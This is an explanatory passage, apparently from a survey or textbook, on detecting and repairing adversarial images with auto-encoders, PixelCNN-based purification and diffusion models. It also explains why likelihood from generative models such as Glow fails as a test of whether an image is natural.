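Reducing the code from 128 numbers to 4 considerably improved detection of abnormal chest X-rays, but even the best codes detected them rather poorly. On the Brain Tumor scans, a code of 4 numbers was already too small, and with a single number the healthy scans usually had larger errors than the abnormal ones. The best size depends on how much healthy scans vary, and finding it by this method requires abnormal scans. Lesions are often larger and more distinct than adversarial perturbations, so these results are only a rough guide to how well auto-encoders would detect attacks.

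### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025) showed in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an auto-encoder can reconstruct an input almost perfectly even if the input is nothing like the training data and the code is very narrow. They began with linear auto-encoders, which project each input onto a subspace. Projection doesn't change a point that is already in the subspace, so its reconstruction error is zero. Because the subspace extends without limit, such a point can be arbitrarily far from all the training data.

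In the three-pixel example, the auto-encoder would reproduce (50, 50, 50) perfectly, although clean values only range from 0 to 1. Real image files can't hold such values, which limits how far an input can be from the clean images. But a subspace fitted to photographs also contains combinations of the principal directions that don't look like photographs, and a linear auto-encoder reproduces those perfectly too.

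Non-linear auto-encoders can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained small ones on two-dimensional data that encoded each point as a single number. Some had ReLU hidden units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. When trained on a single Gaussian cluster, such a network reconstructed points in an area well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area that the clean points occupied. Networks trained on points along a curve had even larger areas of near-perfect reconstruction outside the data.

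Bouman and Heskes explain this by noting that, beyond a certain distance from the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network computes a fixed linear function from there outwards. If its encoder and decoder roughly match, it behaves like a linear auto-encoder and reproduces points along a line leading away from the data.

They also tested sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large or very small inputs. These largely avoided the problem on a single cluster, but with two clusters, the error in an area between them was lower than for many clean points. This resembles the valley in the ±1 example, although these auto-encoders were not trained to remove noise.

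Bouman and Heskes then trained convolutional auto-encoders, a type designed for images, on selected MNIST digits. Each code had only two numbers, so they could search the whole code space for codes that decoded to images the network reconstructed with very small error. In a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found an image that had some features of these digits but didn't look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. A network trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error of any training image was 1.61.

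With only two numbers in the code, these networks can't be copying everything, so the identity shortcut is not the cause. The comparison does favour the constructed images, because they came from the decoder and so contain only details it can produce. A real handwritten digit has individual details that an auto-encoder with a two-number code can't reproduce.

Bouman and Heskes call these images adversarial anomalies, but they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because no classifier was involved and none of the images was a small alteration of a clean digit. The experiments disprove the claim that unfamiliar inputs always have large reconstruction errors, but they don't measure how often an auto-encoder keeps a small perturbation.

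The problem also didn't appear in every network. It depended on the digits chosen and the random starting weights. Some areas of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Some of these areas were harmless. One, in the network trained on 0s and 1s, corresponded to 1s written at an unusual slant, which a detector should accept.

Checking the code for unusual values can't reliably detect abnormal images, because many different images share the same code and an abnormal image can have an ordinary one. When repairing an adversarial example, we want the attacked image to get the same code as the clean one, so that both produce the same output. Only the reconstruction error can then reveal the attack.

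Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained auto-encoder for abnormal images with low reconstruction errors before relying on it. If the code is large, one can't try every combination of its values, but an iterative method like projected gradient descent could search for such images. Failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. Testing on clean images alone isn't enough either, because a network that will miss future anomalies may reconstruct clean images just as well as one that won't.

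## Detecting and correcting adversarial images by reconstruction

An auto-encoder trained on clean images can protect a classifier in two ways. A detector can reject an input that differs too much from the auto-encoder's reconstruction of it, or the classifier can label the reconstruction instead of the input, which should help if the auto-encoder has removed most of the perturbation. Bouman and Heskes showed that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a normal image, but a defence can still be useful if attacks rarely produce abnormal images with low error.

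The attackers in this section know the classifier but not the defence. Defence-aware attacks, which come later, can do far better.

If a detector trained only on clean images still catches attacks, this supports the idea that attacked images are unusual. A detector trained on attacked images may only have learned to recognise the traces of one attack, so it could succeed even if attacked images were as probable as clean ones.

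### MagNet

Meng and Chen combined detection and repair in MagNet, which trains only on clean images and leaves the classifier unchanged. MagNet processes an incoming image as follows:

1. Auto-encoders reconstruct the image.
2. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, MagNet rejects the image.
3. If the classifier's output for the reconstruction differs too much from its output for the image, MagNet also rejects the image.
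4. Otherwise, the classifier labels a reconstruction instead of the image. Meng and Chen call the auto-encoder that produces it the reformer.

Meng and Chen set the thresholds using 5,000 clean validation images. For MNIST, they choose each threshold so that at most 0.1% of these images exceed it. They measure reconstruction error with the L¹ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between input and output, and the L² distance, which gives more weight to a few large differences.

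Step 3 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives for the image, Q the list for the reconstruction, and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the two lists are the same and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose there are only two classes and the classifier gives a clean cat photograph probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 before reconstruction and 0.85 and 0.15 after it. The divergence is about 0.003. If the probabilities change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is about 0.28.

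Meng and Chen found that comparing the classifier's probabilities before and after reconstruction doesn't work if the classifier is extremely confident. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with exponentials. If the leading class is ahead by 20 before reconstruction and by 10 after it, its probability is almost exactly 1 both times, and the divergence is only about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them. With T = 10, the leads become 2 and 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to about 0.018.

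### Why small perturbations need the second detector

As with the linear auto-encoder earlier, removing a small perturbation hardly changes the reconstruction error. We can estimate the effect from measurements in *Nowhere to Hide*. Its auto-encoder reproduced clean CIFAR-10 images with an average squared error of 0.00051 per colour value, or about 1.57 per image. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were 0.16 to 0.18 units long. Removing one would add its squared length, about 0.03, to the squared error and so increase it by roughly 2%. The error probably varies much more than that from one clean image to another. A gradient-sign perturbation with a budget of 26 was 5.4 units long, and removing it would make the squared error about 20 times as large.

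Minimum-distance attacks usually leave the image just past the decision boundary, so the auto-encoder can restore the correct label by moving the image slightly, back across the boundary. Even this slight move changes the classifier's output a great deal.

Reconstruction changes the label less often when the perturbation is larger. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a variational auto-encoder that reconstructs an image's frequency components instead of its pixels. Reconstruction changed the classifier's label for 64% of attacked images at a perturbation budget of 2, but only 47% at a budget of 4 and 39% at a budget of 8. It also changed the label of 20% of normal images. A detector that relied on label changes alone would raise many false alarms and miss most of the stronger attacks.

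Meng and Chen found that MagNet's reformer and detectors complemented each other against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. The attack has a confidence setting, which determines how far the wrong class must score above the others. At low confidence, the reformer usually restored the correct label. At high confidence, the perturbations were larger and the reformer was less effective, but the detectors caught more of the attacked images. Neither worked at its best in a range between the two, but MagNet still detected or corrected over 80% of attacked images.

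### MagNet's results

The table shows the results for ten attacks on each dataset. With MagNet, a result counts as correct if MagNet either rejects the attacked image or labels it correctly.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, smaller budget | 96.8% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Gradient sign, larger budget | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
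| Iterative L∞, smaller budget | 95.2% | 100.0% | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative L∞, larger budget | 72.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative L², smaller budget | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative L², larger budget | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L² | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
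| Carlini-Wagner L⁰ | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The gradient-sign attacks on MNIST were very weak. Their budgets were only 1.3 and 2.6 brightness levels, and the classifier labelled over 90% of the attacked images correctly without a defence. The CIFAR-10 attacks are a better test. MagNet did worse against the smaller budget than the larger one in all three pairs of CIFAR-10 attacks, which fits the idea that small perturbations are harder to detect.

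The scoring rule also makes MagNet look better at repair than it was. A defence that rejected every image would score 100%, so the results mean little without the accuracy on clean images. MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen used one reconstruction-error detector with a false-alarm limit of 0.5% and two divergence detectors with a limit of 1% each. If these limits held on the test images, false alarms could explain at most 2.5 of the 3.8 points lost. The rest would come from the reformer, which changed some clean images enough that the classifier mislabelled them.

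The auto-encoders that MagNet used on CIFAR-10 resembled smoothing filters, and smoothing is apparently enough to undo many perturbations. They had three layers that each combined values from a 3×3 patch, so every output pixel depended on only a 7×7 patch of the input. Their hidden layers contained about as many numbers as the image, so they didn't have to compress it. Training added random noise with a standard deviation of about 6 brightness levels. Such a network can learn that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but not much about whole objects, so MagNet's success doesn't show that its auto-encoders learned what cats or lorries look like.

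Meng and Chen's pictures of reformed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images can also be interpreted in two ways. The original perturbations have no obvious pattern, but the differences that remain after repair have the shapes of the objects in the images. This might be because the auto-encoder removed only the off-manifold part of the perturbation, or because it blurs every edge in any image, attacked or not.

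Meng and Chen themselves could not rule out that MagNet did well only because existing attacks were too weak.

### Searching for a more probable image

PixelDefend, the purification method of Song and colleagues, uses the density model directly. Instead of passing the image through an auto-encoder, it searches for the most probable image that is close to the input:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

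Here x is the input, x* is the purified image, and p is the probability that PixelCNN assigns. The limit ε_defend, which was 16 for CIFAR-10, bounds how much x* can differ from x, just as an attacker's budget bounds the adversarial perturbation.

An exact search is impossible in practice, because each of the 3,072 values can take up to 33 levels. Song and colleagues instead tried following the gradient of the probability with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimisation method. They took ten test images, attacked each with the gradient-sign method, and started the search from 100 random points per image. Most attempts made the images less probable than before. They attribute this to the rugged shape of PixelCNN's probability function, which makes its gradient a poor guide to where more probable images lie.

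They therefore used a greedy method that doesn't need gradients:

1. Take the first colour value, at the top left of the image.
2. List all levels within 16 of it that are also between 0 and 255.
3. Ask PixelCNN for the probability of each level, given the values purified so far.
4. Replace the value with the most probable level on the list.
5. Repeat for the next value until the end of the image.

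Suppose the purified values in a patch of sky are all near 200 and the next input value is 208. The allowed levels run from 192 to 224. If PixelCNN assigns the highest probability in this range to 200, the method changes the value to 200 and uses it when predicting later values.

The greedy method doesn't always find the most probable image, because it ignores how each choice affects later ones. For example, if the most probable first value has a probability of 0.6 and the best value after it 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.30. A first value with a probability of 0.4 followed by a second with 0.9 would give 0.36. The method still made attacked images much more probable, though less probable than clean ones. After purification, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images were almost impossible to distinguish from clean images by their p-values. PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second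 on a graphics processor of the time.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues compared PixelDefend with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training set, and with feature squeezing. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image slightly, without using a model of natural images. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly at a budget of 8. The classifier is a ResNet unless the table names VGG.

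| Defence | Clean | Gradient sign | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Feature squeezing | 84 | 20 | 0 | 75 | 78 |
| Adversarial training (gradient sign) | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training (basic iterative) | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 |
| PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |
| PixelDefend, VGG | 82 | 62 | 61 | 76 | 79 |
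| PixelDefend and adversarial training (gradient sign) | 88 | 68 | 69 | 85 | 84 |
| Adaptive PixelDefend and adversarial training (gradient sign) | 90 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 80 |

Song and colleagues judge each defence by its worst result, because an attacker can choose the attack. The best earlier defence by this standard was adversarial training with the basic iterative method, at 32%. PixelDefend alone reached 46%, and the best combination reached 70%.

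The 70% result depended on information about the attacks as well as on clean images. Its classifier had trained on gradient-sign attacks, and Song and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to choose a threshold for adaptive PixelDefend. The fairest test of the density explanation is the ordinary ResNet with ordinary PixelDefend, which reached 46%. VGG reached 61% in the same test, so changing the classifier made as much difference as many defences do.

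PixelDefend's best results provide the least evidence about density. It raised accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images from 0% to 78%, but feature squeezing, which only coarsens the colours and smooths the image, did equally well. Almost any slight change to the image seems to undo these perturbations. The other two attacks provide better evidence for the density model. Accuracy with feature squeezing was 20% on gradient-sign images and 0% on basic iterative images, whereas with PixelDefend it was 46% on both.

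Repair became less reliable as perturbations grew. With the ordinary ResNet, accuracy on purified gradient-sign images was 73% at a budget of 2, 46% at 8 and 24% at 16. PixelDefend could change each value by 16 levels, enough in principle to undo all of these perturbations, but the most probable nearby image need not be the original.

### The cost to clean images

PixelDefend lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. It cannot distinguish unusual real details from perturbations, so it moves both towards pixel values that are more probable under PixelCNN. A bright street lamp in a dark scene may be real, but PixelDefend can still dim it by 16 levels. Without a limit on the changes, the greedy method would turn every image into the same one.

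The adaptive version is meant to avoid this by leaving images alone if they are already probable enough. For CIFAR-10, the threshold was 3.2 bits per dimension, slightly above the clean average of 3.0. Combined with adversarial training, this raised clean accuracy from 88% to 90%, but accuracy on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images fell by four points, probably because some of them were also under the threshold and went to the classifier unpurified.

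### Shallow auto-encoders

*Nowhere to Hide* presents AEAE, a simpler relative of MagNet that detects adversarial images with a single auto-encoder. AEAE measures an image's reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's output after reconstruction, then passes both numbers to an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits a set of points at random and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits are enough to isolate it. The auto-encoder and the forest train only on clean images.

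On CIFAR-10, AEAE detected all gradient-sign, basic iterative and PGD attacks at budgets of 8 and 16, and 81% to 86% of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. PGD images were distinguishable by their reconstruction error and Carlini-Wagner images by the change in the classifier's output, as expected from the argument about small perturbations.

In the same tests, MagNet caught only 7% of attacks on average. The comparison is uneven because AEAE rejected 10% of clean images and MagNet only 0.8%. It also counts only rejections, not images that MagNet's reformer repaired. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with Meng and Chen's. *Nowhere to Hide* reports that MagNet caught 0.7% of gradient-sign attacks at a budget of 8, whereas Meng and Chen had reported 99.9% success at a budget of 6.4. To reach 99.9% while rejecting almost no images, the classifier would have had to label repaired images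 more accurately than clean ones. Differences in how the two groups trained MagNet or chose test images may explain the gap.

AEAE's false-alarm rate is uncertain. The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 clean images, so a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 18%. *Nowhere to Hide* doesn't list false alarms for ImageNet, but its precision figures (the share of rejected images that were attacks) imply that AEAE rejected 14 of the 50 clean images in most tests and 23 in the Carlini-Wagner tests. Rejecting images at random at that last rate would catch 46% of attacks, whereas AEAE caught 60–84%.

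AEAE's auto-encoder also lacked a narrow code, since its smallest layer held about 8,000 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Its results show that a small network trained on clean images can be a useful filter, but they don't test the claim that a limited code can't store a perturbation.

### Reconstructing hidden layers

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, reconstructed the classifier's features instead of the image. They trained a separate auto-encoder on each of several hidden layers, using only clean images. They reasoned that each layer can enlarge a small difference in its input, so a perturbation that is barely measurable in the pixels may be obvious several layers later.

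Wójcik and colleagues recorded the reconstruction error and the code length at each layer. The reconstruction error measures how far the features have moved off the manifold of clean features, and the code length indicates whether they have moved to an unusual place along that manifold. As they increased the perturbation budget, the reconstruction error generally changed more than the code length, and it was also more useful for detection. Gradient-sign attacks were visible in early layers, whereas DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks often became visible only in the last ones.

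Wójcik and colleagues built two versions of the final detector. One was an isolation forest trained only on clean images, and the other was trained on examples of the same attack it was later tested on. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results on the measure Cai and colleagues used, which here is the share of random pairs in which the attacked image scored higher than the normal one. The normal images included some with random noise.

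| Attack | ResNet, clean only | ResNet, trained on attacks | DenseNet, clean only | DenseNet, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 97.2% | 100.0% | 78.4% | 100.0% |
| Basic iterative | 94.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepFool | 78.2% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 91.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 74.3% | 95.0% | 68.2% | 97.8% |
| PGD | 77.3% | 97.4% | 94.2% | 99.6% |

The version trained on attacks also used the complete codes, not just the two numbers per layer, but this explains little of the gap. When Wójcik and colleagues restricted this version to the same two numbers, its average score fell by only one point, so most of the gap comes from training on attacks. Those numbers contain the information needed to recognise a Carlini-Wagner image, but a detector trained only on clean images often fails to identify the image as abnormal.

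Even the clean-only results provide little evidence about the density of the images themselves, because the features come from the classifier under attack, as in the batch tests described earlier.

### Detectors that learn from attacks

The method of Gao, Lin and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a detector relies on examples of attacks. They trained variational auto-encoders on normal images, then trained a second network on attacked images to identify suspicious reconstruction errors, measured as differences between the classifier's features before and after reconstruction.

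On CIFAR-10, the pixel-based version scored 92% on the same measure when the attacks used the protected classifier's own gradients, and 89% when they were made with a different, normally trained network. It scored 52%, almost exactly chance, on attacks made with two adversarially trained networks together. Using a separate network to compute the features raised that score to 67%. Much of what the detector learned evidently applied only to attacks on one kind of classifier.

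### Masked auto-encoders

A masked auto-encoder hides random patches of an image and predicts them from the visible patches. It can't succeed by copying its input, because the input lacks the hidden patches. Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, trained one on about a million clean ImageNet photographs and used its prediction error to both detect and repair adversarial images.

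To detect adversarial images, they compared the errors on incoming images with those on clean images using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They set the false-alarm rate at 20%, which is very high for practical use.

To repair an image, they searched for a small change that would reduce the prediction error. They started from random noise and followed the gradient, much as an iterative attack does, but used the auto-encoder's error instead of the classifier's loss. Gradient search had failed with PixelCNN, but here it brought the errors of repaired images most of the way back to those of clean ones.

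The table shows how well each step worked with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

| Attack | Detected | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, budget 8 | 97% | 6% | 21% |
| PGD, budget 8 | 91% | 0% | 21% |
| PGD, budget 16 | 98% | 0% | 13% |
| AutoAttack | 82% | 0% | 22% |
| PGD with an L² limit | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The attacks that were hardest to detect were the easiest to repair, and vice versa. MagNet's detectors and reformer had complemented each other in the same way. The classifier still mislabeled most attacked images after repair, so returning the prediction error to normal is not enough to restore the correct label. Repair helped much less when the classifier had already been adversarially trained, raising accuracy from 20% to 23% at a PGD budget of 8.

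Tsai and colleagues also tried the contrastive loss that Mao and colleagues had used for repair. Accuracy with this loss was between 0% and 18%, depending on the attack. They argue that contrastive training encourages a network to discard most of the detail in an image, whereas predicting hidden patches forces it to keep that detail.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the incoming image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on clean images and random noise, without any attacks. Meng and Chen had considered a reformer that only adds noise, but rejected it because noise alters clean and attacked images indiscriminately. Diffusion purification instead follows the noise with a model of what clean images look like.

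The noise can hide the perturbation. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to a clean image and to an attacked version at a distance ‖δ‖ from it. The two noisy images then come from overlapping distributions. The model receives only the noisy image, so it can't recover a difference that the noise has hidden. For any label, the probability of getting it from the clean image and the probability of getting it from the attacked one can therefore differ by at most

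2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below z. Unlike the defences above, this limit doesn't depend on how a network treats unfamiliar inputs.

The guarantee from adding noise is only useful against small perturbations. At s = 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, the two probabilities can differ by at most 25 percentage points for a Carlini-Wagner perturbation of length 0.16. For a gradient-sign perturbation with a budget of 8, which has length 1.74, the limit is 99.9 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Much more noise would hide this perturbation too, but also most of the picture. At moderate noise levels, purification again depends on the model moving the image in the right direction.

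A diffusion model randomly generates one of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so its output can be sharp but varies from run to run. A denoising auto-encoder instead averages all of those images, which tends to blur the result.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clean points form a thin band, an attack moves (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0.1), and the label changes where the first coordinate reaches 0.55. With a noise variance of 0.01, an ideal diffusion model returns a point in the band, so it removes nearly all of the off-manifold change. But the output's first coordinate has a mean of 0.594 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the output gets the correct label only about 38% of the time. If we purify the clean point instead, the output gets the wrong label about 35% of the time. A majority vote over many runs would give the correct label for the clean point but not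 for the attacked point, because purification leaves the change along the band almost intact.

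## Where likelihood fails as a test of naturalness

PixelDefend and the p-value test rely on a density model giving natural images a higher likelihood than unnatural ones. This assumption can fail even without an attack.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on one dataset and measured the likelihood of images from another. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers, trained so that the numbers follow a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian, p_z. The density of the image is then

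log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks the volume around x.

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of 32×32 colour pictures of house numbers. They trained another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits. The table gives average bits per dimension, so lower values mean more probable images.

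| Training dataset | Its training images | Its test images | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. An average house number is therefore about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as probable as an average CIFAR-10 test image, even though the model was not trained on house numbers. Song and colleagues used house numbers as their example of covariate shift, but a test that rejects only improbable images would accept nearly all of the house numbers.

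Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with PixelCNN, the type of model Song and colleagues used, and with a variational auto-encoder. Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the training data. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models hardly changed it. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, as one would expect.

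They first suspected the volume term, which was higher for house numbers. But a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image also preferred house numbers. They then approximated this version's log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image, which is similar for the two datasets. The difference in average log-likelihood between house numbers and CIFAR-10 becomes

(1/2σ²) × Σ α_c² × (variance of CIFAR-10 in channel c − variance of house numbers in channel c)

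where the sum runs over the three colour channels, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, and each α_c depends on the network's weights. The variances, added up over all pixel positions, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers. Since squares can't be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the weights are. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean but a smaller variance.

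They acknowledge that the approximation is crude, but they could test its prediction. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey reduces the variance, which should raise the likelihood, and it did for both datasets.

### The most probable images are not typical

A smaller variance can raise the average likelihood even if the density model is perfect. Suppose a natural colour value follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model matches this distribution exactly. Values from another source have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from a shared constant, the average log-density under the model is minus half the variance, so it is −0.5 for natural values and −0.125 for the others. For images made of 3,072 independent values, the average log-likelihood is therefore 1,152 nats higher for the other source than for natural images.

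This is possible because natural images lie away from the peak of the density. In the simplified Gaussian model used earlier, the density peaks at the average image, where it is about 1,536 nats, or a factor of 10⁶⁶⁷, higher than at a typical clean image. But almost all clean images are about 1.11 units from the average, and the chance of finding one at less than half that distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. The volume near the peak is so small that hardly any images fall there despite the high density.

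Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set. *SCOPED* (2025) defines it using the entropy H, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. An image is typical if its −log p(x) is close to H. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in n dimensions, the typical set is a thin shell of radius σ√n. An image can fall outside the typical set because its density is too low or too high.

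Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula, which they take from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If P is the distribution of natural images, Q another distribution and p the model, then

average of log p over P − average of log p over Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero if they are identical, so KL(P‖p) is zero for a perfect model. Even then, the foreign images have the higher average likelihood if their entropy is low enough to outweigh their mismatch with the model. In the example of a single colour value, the mismatch is 0.318 nats and the entropy difference is −0.693 nats, which add up to the same gap of −0.375.

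Researchers dispute whether the typical-set account explains the results for trained networks. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the failures to errors in the learned densities. An observation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) favours the typical-set account. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave the images it generated notably lower likelihoods than images from outside its training data. Generated images follow the model's own distribution, so a mismatch with that distribution can't explain their low likelihoods.

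### Density depends on the coordinates

Another problem is that a density changes when someone rewrites the same images in different coordinates. If y is an invertible function of a single value x, then

density of y = density of x / |dy/dx|

If brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If we store y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2x), which is 5 at a dark value of x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at a bright value of x = 0.9. The pixels and their frequencies are unchanged, but the dark value now has nine times the density of the bright one. For two images with 3,072 independent values, all 0.1 in one and all 0.9 in the other, the ratio of their densities goes from 1 to about 10²⁹³¹.

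A suitable choice of coordinates can make every value equally dense. For example, if a single variable has any continuous distribution, replacing each value x with the probability of getting a value below x gives a uniform density. Whether an image has low density therefore depends on how it is represented, and nothing in the image itself makes stored pixel values the right representation.

PixelCNN avoids part of this problem because it assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values. Relabelling the 256 levels one-to-one leaves those probabilities unchanged. The choice of coordinates still matters through the file format, which determines how much of the brightness range each level covers.

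### Noise, smoothness and compression

The number −log₂ p(x) is roughly how many bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the image. Plain images compress better than detailed ones. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Serrà and others found a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and how much PNG can compress it.

The images at both extremes of likelihood are far from natural. Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model gave a uniformly grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, and gave random static 15.773. The grey image's score was well below the average for house numbers. A model can get a good average likelihood by learning that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and they are even more similar in a photo of a number on a plain wall than in one of a dog on grass.

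Bomatter and colleagues measured how ordinary kinds of image damage affect the likelihoods assigned by a newer flow trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often a randomly chosen damaged image had a lower likelihood than a randomly chosen clean one. A value below 50% means the damaged image usually had the higher likelihood, so a likelihood test would usually rate it as more natural.

| Damage | Damaged image less likely than clean |
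|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot, impulse or speckle noise | 100% |
| Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels | 84% |
| JPEG compression | 45% |
| Defocus or motion blur | 26% |
| Gaussian or zoom blur | 20% |
| Changed contrast | 19% |

This fits Song and colleagues' remark that PixelCNN is sensitive in only one direction. Noise makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, while most kinds of blur make it easier.

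Kim and Yoon reversed the house-number result by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers but not to the CIFAR-10 images. With very little noise, Glow still gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or 2.5 brightness levels, Glow ranked nearly all of them below the CIFAR-10 images. The noisy images still showed house numbers, so the noise, not the subject, changed the ranking.

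In a further experiment, they set the strength of the noise separately for each image, according to how little its features resembled those of the training images. They then gave the flow only the noise, so the only information it had about each image was the noise's strength. Its likelihoods separated the datasets about as well as when it also received the image.

### Blended images and the value of a label

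Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, studied models closer to those used against adversarial examples. They trained versions of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class, so the same model could estimate densities and choose labels. They then blended pairs of real images from different classes:

blend = α × second image + (1 − α) × first image, with α between 0 and 1

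A half-and-half blend of a ship and a horse looks like a double exposure, not a natural image of either class, so a useful density model should give it a low likelihood. On MNIST, the likelihood did drop between the two digits, and every blend stayed above the threshold for natural images in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs.

On CIFAR-10, the model assigned the blends slightly higher likelihoods on average than the real images. Fetaya and colleagues tested 1,179 pairs, and every blend passed a threshold that only 78.6% of real test images pass. The comparison slightly favours the blends, because both images in each pair had to pass the threshold first.

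Variance probably explains much of this. If two unrelated images have the same variance, their half-and-half blend has half that variance, since (½)² + (½)² = ½. Blending therefore lowers the contrast, much as moving an image towards grey does. A blend of two digits, however, has half-bright strokes that hardly ever occur in MNIST.

Fetaya and colleagues also tested whether results were better on MNIST only because its classes are easier to tell apart. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 images. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for blends followed the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. Good results on plain digits are therefore weak evidence about photographs, even when the labels are just as easy to predict.

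Their other argument concerns how little a label contributes to likelihood. The log-likelihood of an image x together with its label y is

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

A model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10, whatever the image, loses only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of log-likelihood. An average CIFAR-10 test image has a negative log-likelihood of about 7,400 nats under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow. The loss from ignoring the label is about 0.03% of that total, so training for likelihood does little to make the model learn what an image shows.

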